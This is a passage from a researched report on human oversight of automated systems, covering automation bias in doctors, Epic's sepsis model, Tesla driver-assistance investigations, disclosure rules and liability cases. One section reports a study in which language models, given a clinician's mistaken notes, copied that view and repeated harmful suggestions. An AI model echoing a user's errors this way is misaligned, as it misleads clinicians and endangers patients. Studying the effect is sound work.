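Drivers can also learn to respond to attention reminders without paying more attention to the road. In a month-long IIHS study published in 2024, people using Tesla's Autopilot soon got better at responding to reminders before they escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. Over the weeks, they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around the time of the reminders. An eye-tracking camera is harder to get around than a sensor in the wheel, but someone can stare at the road while thinking about work. Monitoring therefore helps with only part of the first step of an override, which is noticing the error.

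### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose the skills they need in an emergency now has some support from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after four Polish centres began using it to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

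The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. If the drop is a real loss of skill, it affects the second step, because a doctor who no longer spots growths unaided is unlikely to notice when the software misses one.

Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognizing that an instrument had failed and keeping track of their position without the map display. Practice at steering may therefore help drivers and pilots less than practice at working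 out what has gone wrong.

There is less evidence about people who use lane centring. Driving in town may maintain their steering skills, but a new driver who has always had assistance may never have learned to watch for the hazards it usually handles.

### Training, delayed advice and second looks

All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Drivers get much less training. Of the Subaru owners, 59% had learned about their monitoring system at the dealership and 46% by trial and error.

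Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

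The ratings came from three other language models, so the light would presumably be green whenever all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT. Few hospitals would use a tool that was wrong half the time. If errors were rarer, the lights would flag fewer of them, and doctors might stop looking at the lights.

A hospital could instead hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with a second group of clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong predictions. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But these clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it than they did when no AI was involved. They may have taken the message as a hint that nothing was wrong with the patient, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions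 to hide, and a hospital wouldn't have those diagnoses.

Making doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not always keep them independent. Chanda's physicians all wrote down their own answers first and still gave up a third of the correct ones that the model contradicted. In Everett's trial, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. An early answer still leaves a record, so a hospital can check later whether the AI improved it.

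In the sepsis experiment, giving physicians vaguer advice so that they would do more of the reasoning themselves didn't help. Those who saw two or three options to consider chose optimal treatments in 47.9% of decisions, and those who saw options to avoid did so in 42.9%, compared with 56.3% for those who got one plain recommendation. Several complained that conflicting options were confusing, and physicians may find it easier to dispute a single definite recommendation.

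A hospital that requires a second look from an AI has to decide what information to give it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published cases, sometimes with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis. With the notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, even though they had been told to do their own analysis. GPT-4o included it almost 30 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. Many models also repeated harmful suggestions from the notes.

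A doctor who reads such an answer may think the AI has confirmed her view when it has partly copied that view. She can avoid this by asking for the AI's opinion before giving her own. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the doctor was unsure, and this also recovered accuracy.

None of this helps much when a driver has only three seconds to react. The second check has to come from another system in the car, such as automatic emergency braking, which doesn't need the driver's attention. But a backup can miss the same hazard as the main system. In the Mountain View crash, the collision warning system gave no alert and the emergency braking did not activate.

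## Whether knowing how a system works leads to better overrides

Doctors and drivers might catch more of a system's errors if they knew how it worked, and many policies on human oversight assume they would. American law regulates medical software more lightly when a clinician can check the basis of its advice. But a system can be opaque in several unrelated ways, and information that a hospital needs may be useless to a nurse or a driver.

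### Complexity, secrecy, missing results and unclear displays

Some models are too complex to follow. If software combines the outputs of several hundred decision trees, even an engineer with the full code can't easily see why one patient scored 40 and another 15. Publishing the code wouldn't help a nurse. A hospital or regulator can still test the model by running cases through it and comparing the scores with what happened to the patients.

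A vendor may also keep a simple model secret. Analysts at a hospital or a regulator could check the formula for inputs that make no sense, but a nurse responding to an alert has no time to do that.

Often nobody has measured how well a system works in the place where people use it. A hospital needs those measurements when it buys alert software and when it sets the threshold for an alert. Nurses can use one of them, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), because an alert that is right 12% of the time deserves a different response from one that is right 80% of the time.

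Finally, a display may not show what the system is doing now. This matters most to drivers, since a car's state can change several times a minute. Even a driver who had read all of the software's code couldn't tell from the code whether assisted steering was on. Regulators can address this by testing displays and warnings, without having to understand the whole model.

### What hospitals knew about Epic's sepsis model

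More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. The original version was a penalized logistic regression, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). This fairly simple formula gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results.

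Epic told hospitals that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

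Most of the correct alerts were for patients staff were already treating. Of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

In a reply quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do first and had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold also would not change the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also told TechTarget that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, which is a fair point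 in the model's favour.

Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs. If so, hospitals could read the model and still didn't know how badly it might perform, because the formula didn't show what Epic had counted as a success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis had little clinical meaning.

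The list of inputs might have made a careful analyst suspicious because it included antibiotics. Doctors prescribe those when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on the doctors' own decisions.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested that suspicion. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A nurse could use that result directly, because alerts before the culture were hardly better than chance and alerts after it add little to what the team already suspects.

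### A better model that is harder to read

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic later said that hospitals using it had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives.

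The 2026 validation by Wong and Currey's team largely supports that claim. It covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own patients. The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold, although its formula is harder to follow. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

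| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at the hospitals in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two. So a doctor who moves between hospitals can't assume a score means the same thing at each one.

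The model's scores in the first hour of a patient's stay are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result came back. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches none of them, it catches about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%) rather than 60%. An emergency doctor who knew this would not be reassured by a low score in a patient who had just arrived.

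False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, or silence some of them, to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died or whether clinicians overrode the right alerts.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system and checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 of the 198,494 visits involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the vendor also states which definition it used. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors use when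 they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. There was no comparable drop when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff.

They also point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so a busy doctor could easily read it that way.

According to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second.

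### Which functions are on

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing. For example, a driver swerves around debris, which cancels the automatic steering but leaves cruise control on. She feels the car holding its speed and assumes it is steering as well. The car drifts out of the lane at the next bend. Nothing has malfunctioned, and she would have steered if she had known she had to.

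Drivers can also make the opposite mistake. A driver who thinks cruise control is off may be surprised when the car speeds up as the lane ahead clears. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's survey of owners showed that people can misunderstand their own cars' steering for as long as they own them, so a better manual probably won't solve this. Drivers would have less to remember if the car made a clear sound when it stopped steering, or if speed and steering control always ended together. With the second design, though, a small steering correction would also cancel help with the speed.

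Drivers may also not know why the car has braked. A display could highlight the object that the car detected, but at 70 mph the car travels 63 metres during a two-second glance at the display. The explanation is more useful afterwards. A driver who learns that her car braked for a shadow under a bridge can be ready to press the accelerator there the next day, if she first checks that the road is clear.

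### Glare, fog and nine crashes

The driver may see clearly when the car's cameras can't. Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, and low sun, fog or dust can blind them. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

The road safety agency NHTSA doubts that this software works well enough. It opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes, and on 18 March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and six more incidents to examine. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead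 or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the glare problem. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know which cars had the updated warning system.

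NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, describes a concern close to mode confusion, which is that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or may not have known that they were responsible for stepping in. A warning about glare would help a driver who knows that she has to supervise the car, but it might mean nothing to one who thinks the car doesn't need supervision. The agency only inferred these possibilities from the circumstances of the crashes.

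Such a warning has to come early enough for the driver to act on it. Suppose glare hides a stationary car from the cameras and the driver has to brake. At 70 mph, a driver who takes three seconds to take over needs about 164 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least that far before the stationary car. The system can't warn her about a car it hasn't detected, only that the cameras' view is poor. To be safe, it has to give that warning as soon as the view deteriorates, whether or not anything is in the way.

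Glare is common, so a car that followed this rule strictly would give many warnings on empty roads, and drivers might start to ignore them. A quieter warning, however, is easier to miss. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by the website Electrek, states that Tesla changed the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024. If that is accurate, a driver would have to be looking at the screen to notice the alert.

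A regulator can use information that drivers could not. In its letter, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility, then to alert the driver, then to disengage. It also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Outsiders can see much less. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla also redacted the reasons its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes in two other fatal crashes.

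### Trusting advice more and judging it better

Explanations are supposed to help people decide when to overrule a system, but they can also make its advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. An experiment that measures only average accuracy may not distinguish the two effects.

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 60% of the tool's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 75% and 45%. She trusts the tool more, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 points.

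| | Doctor's correct answers without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 80 of the 100 cases | 62 | 71 |
| Tool right in 20 of the 100 cases | 68 | 59 |

The explanations have the same effect on the doctor with both tools, but they look helpful with the good tool and harmful with the bad one. To find out whether the explanations improve her overrides, researchers have to count her responses to right and wrong advice separately.

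In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. When the model was biased, the highlighting could fall on areas unrelated to the disease, which should have given clinicians a reason to distrust the model.

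Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it included explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but this difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

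These results show that most clinicians couldn't use the highlighting to spot a bad prediction. That isn't surprising, since a highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image influenced the prediction but not how. The results don't show that explanations made clinicians gullible, because accuracy with the biased models would then have fallen further. The experiment used written cases and one style of explanation, so a different style might work better.

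Links to sources have mixed effects. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a language model cited guidelines and textbooks. Physicians who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 29 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But when they believed that a citation supported a wrong answer, they switched about as often as they did for correct advice in general. A link lets a doctor check that a passage exists, but she still has to work out whether it applies to her patient, which is often harder.

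Stated confidence can help if it varies from one answer to the next. In the trial that put red, yellow and green lights next to ChatGPT's recommendations, the physicians who saw the lights scored higher, but they also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark. Unlike the lights, that figure was the same for every case, so it could change how much they trusted ChatGPT but couldn't help them decide which answers to reject. The trial can't show how much the lights and the figure each contributed to the higher scores.

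Confidence figures also have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A hospital can check this only by using data from its own patients. Epic's scores would not be calibrated if doctors read them as percentages.

The most useful explanations may be those that prompt the clinician to examine the patient again. When Penda Health's software flagged a baby's fast pulse, the clinical officer could listen to his heart and hear the defect. She did not need to know how the model worked. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that designers could test alerts that list two or three facts for the clinician to check instead of explaining the model's reasoning. Drivers rarely have time to check even a few facts.

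### What American rules require developers to disclose

The United States has two main sets of federal rules on this, one on whether a clinician can review a recommendation and the other on what hospitals learn about the model.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software does not count as a medical device and is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for devices. One of several conditions is that the software lets health professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. Software that does not meet the conditions can still be sold, but as a medical device.

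FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the test. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one published on 6 January. According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

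Previously, software had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency will not enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if a single recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA is stricter about software that supports urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency in the independent-review test because a clinician may have no chance to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation. But it has not defined "time-critical". National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. A sepsis alert seems an obvious candidate for stricter treatment because every hour of delay can matter.

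It is sensible to take time into account, but the test still concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do. The physicians in Chanda's study could review the cited passages and still accepted some wrong advice. A developer could satisfy the test by supplying documents that few clinicians read. The guidance also covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't apply when a patient asks a chatbot about a drug.

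The other rule is aimed more at hospitals. The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, certifies records software, and since the start of 2025 it has required developers to supply "source attributes" for the predictive tools that come with certified products. In a February 2026 comment letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label.

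ASTP/ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to the office's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven; the model card change is one of the revisions. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, and that the proposal would also drop related risk management requirements.

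The main readers of model cards should be the people who buy the software and set its thresholds, so usefulness at the bedside is a poor test of the cards. The office may be right that they have not helped clinicians there, since a nurse is unlikely to open one during a shift. Epic's case suggests that a card is worth having if it states how the developer defined the outcome and which predictions it counted. A hospital that had known Epic dated sepsis from the doctor's own intervention could have guessed that the advertised accuracy was too high. It would still have needed to test the model on its own patients to find out by how much.

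## Who is held liable for an override, or for failing to override

What a doctor or driver knew about a system also matters when someone gets hurt and a court has to decide who pays. Doctors' organizations argue that whoever is held responsible for the result should have control, but courts often hold a person responsible because she had the power to override the system.

### Four outcomes for a doctor

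In an American malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. For a radiologist, according to AJMC (2026), the standard is the knowledge, skill and judgment expected of a reasonably prudent radiologist in similar circumstances. Because doctors are compared with other doctors, a doctor can be wrong without being negligent.

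| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | The patient usually has no injury to sue over | The doctor may be liable if a competent colleague would have spotted the error |
| Doctor rejects it | The doctor may be liable if a competent colleague would have followed it | The patient usually has no injury to sue over |

Suppose software recommends twice the usual dose of a cancer drug. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the cancer spreads, she has a strong defence even if the double dose would have stopped it, because most of her colleagues would have done the same. If she gives the double dose and it injures the patient, she has departed from normal practice, and having followed the software's recommendation is a weak defence.

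Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* conclude that the legally safest way for doctors to use medical AI is to confirm what they already planned to do. The scholars see this as a fault in the law, since software that outperforms doctors is useful only when its advice differs from theirs.

Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, and several questions are open. Once most radiologists use a tool that detects bleeding, a patient could argue that ignoring a flag is itself negligent because competent radiologists heed the tool. It is also unclear how courts will divide liability between the doctor, the hospital that chose the software and the company that made it.

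A doctor who overrides an ordinary medication alert can point out that her colleagues override the same warning nine times out of ten. But the log will show that she saw the alert and dismissed it, and the jury will hear about that alert rather than the forty useless ones before it. If she entered "CCCC" as her reason, she will have trouble persuading anyone that she thought about it.

### What mock jurors think

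Tobia and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received an AI's advice on a drug dose. The four versions of the story differed in whether the AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and whether the doctor accepted the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

Participants were easier on a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give standard care than on one who rejected it. But a doctor who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no such protection, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. If participants had cared only about standard care, that rejection would have protected her. The pattern suggests that people give credit both for standard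 care and for agreeing with the AI, and a doctor who gets nonstandard advice can earn credit for only one of these.

Baird, Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 participants about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed and 682 about one sued for missing a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The radiologist's defence was weaker if an AI had found what the radiologist missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. Only a third did so when told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong.

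In March 2026, *Nature Health* published a follow-up that tested whether a radiologist's way of working affected whether people found a breach of the duty of care. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a study in which 282 participants considered an imaginary case. An AI correctly flagged a 50-year-old patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist disagreed and missed the bleed. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of participants found a breach when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

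With about 140 people in each group, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The second reading did not help the patient, so participants seem to have rewarded the radiologist for the extra effort. It was only a partial defence, because a small majority still found that the radiologist who read the scan twice had not met the standard of care. AJMC's article incorrectly states that the jury found the standard had been met.

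Since researchers assign the versions at random, an experiment like this can show that a detail such as a second reading changes people's judgments. It can't measure how often patients would win, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another before they vote. Tobia told DOTmed that many such cases would never reach a jury.

### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

A radiologist who hears about these results has a reason to go along with the software. In an invented example, an AI flags possible bleeds on 100 scans that she considers clear, and she is right about 95 of them. If she rejects every flag, she misses five bleeds, and each of those patients' lawyers can tell a jury that the software flagged it. If she accepts every flag, 95 patients get needless tests, but hardly any of them will sue.

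The extra tests may be worthwhile for brain bleeds. They are harder to justify when agreeing with the software means a biopsy, as it did for the thyroid specialist whose software flagged a harmless cyst as suspicious. In both cases, the doctor's legal risk comes almost entirely from disagreeing with the software, regardless of what is best for patients.

Bernstein told AJMC that reading every scan twice takes longer but should lower radiologists' liability when they miss something. If a hospital adds the second reading without adding staff, each reading will get less time. Telling jurors how often the software's flags are false might protect doctors with less extra work, but a hospital can do this only if it has measured that rate.

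### RaDonda Vaught and the medicine cabinet

A mistaken override can also lead to a criminal trial. On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old with a brain bleed, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was anxious about the machine, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to get it from an automated cabinet that normally releases only the drugs a pharmacist has approved for that patient.

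Vaught typed "VE" to find Versed, but the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. Versed comes as a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that Vaught had to dissolve, and the cap of the vial carried a warning that it was a paralysing agent. She injected it and left. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

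Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as colleagues identified the vial. The state nursing board revoked her licence. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught told the nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used the override every day and could not get a bag of fluids without it. The hospital was introducing new records software at the time, which had caused delays at the cabinets, although a hospital pharmacy official testified that staff had fixed the problem weeks before. The cabinet offered a paralysing drug after Vaught typed two letters, and the imaging area had no barcode reader that could have caught the mismatch.

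Vanderbilt's doctors reported the death to the medical examiner without mentioning vecuronium. The hospital settled privately with the family and did not report the error to regulators as it should have. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip in 2018 and threatened the hospital's Medicare payments until it produced a plan of correction. A state investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore a heavy burden of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

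The case for blaming Vaught is based much more on her failure to read the vial than on the override. If she had used the override and taken the right drug, nobody would have objected, and the hospital would still have faced the same risk. A cabinet that required more letters of a drug's name, or a second nurse's approval for paralysing drugs, could have prevented the mistake while adding only a few seconds' delay. The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting nurses for mistakes would discourage them from reporting errors.

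### A foot on the accelerator in Key Largo

In Benavides v. Tesla, the driver had overridden one part of the system and was relying on the rest. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control capped the car's speed at 45 mph on that kind of road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator no more than a fifth of the way down and took the car to 62 mph. This suspended the 45 mph cap, but the car kept steering itself.

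McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning about them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the car hit the Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

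The dashboard had displayed a message 66 seconds earlier that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

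Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that no other car would have "stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, said the car lacked a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial. She held that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025).

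In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. That left most of the blame with McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The percentage applied only to compensation. Jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the $243 million total.

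An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victim in Benavides was a third party. Benavides Leon had not chosen to use Autopilot and could not have overridden it.

A louder warning about the Tahoe might have come too late. A video reconstruction showed the car detecting the Tahoe from about 170 feet away, or 1.9 seconds at 62 mph. McGee would have needed longer than that to look up and stop. If the car had braked by itself at 7 m/s² from that point, it would have slowed to about 15 mph by the time it reached the Tahoe. But Tesla says no car in 2019 braked for hazards outside its lane, and the plaintiffs' engineer did not firmly claim that the car's emergency braking should have activated.

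The 23 strikeouts seem a better reason to blame Tesla, since the company had a record of a driver defeating its safeguard. But locking him out might not have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that a lockout would not have stopped him from accelerating, and other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it in October 2024 from a copy of the car's computer. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The company later said in court that the data had been on its servers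 all along.

Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data. At the trial, Tesla argued that the snapshot showed McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car had detected the danger and given no warning. Tesla later argued that the talk of a cover-up had turned the jury against it and accounted for much of the verdict.

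### The judgment on appeal

Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

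Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The judgment stands for now, but Tesla may end up paying much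 less or nothing.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges after Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Records indicated that her phone had been streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

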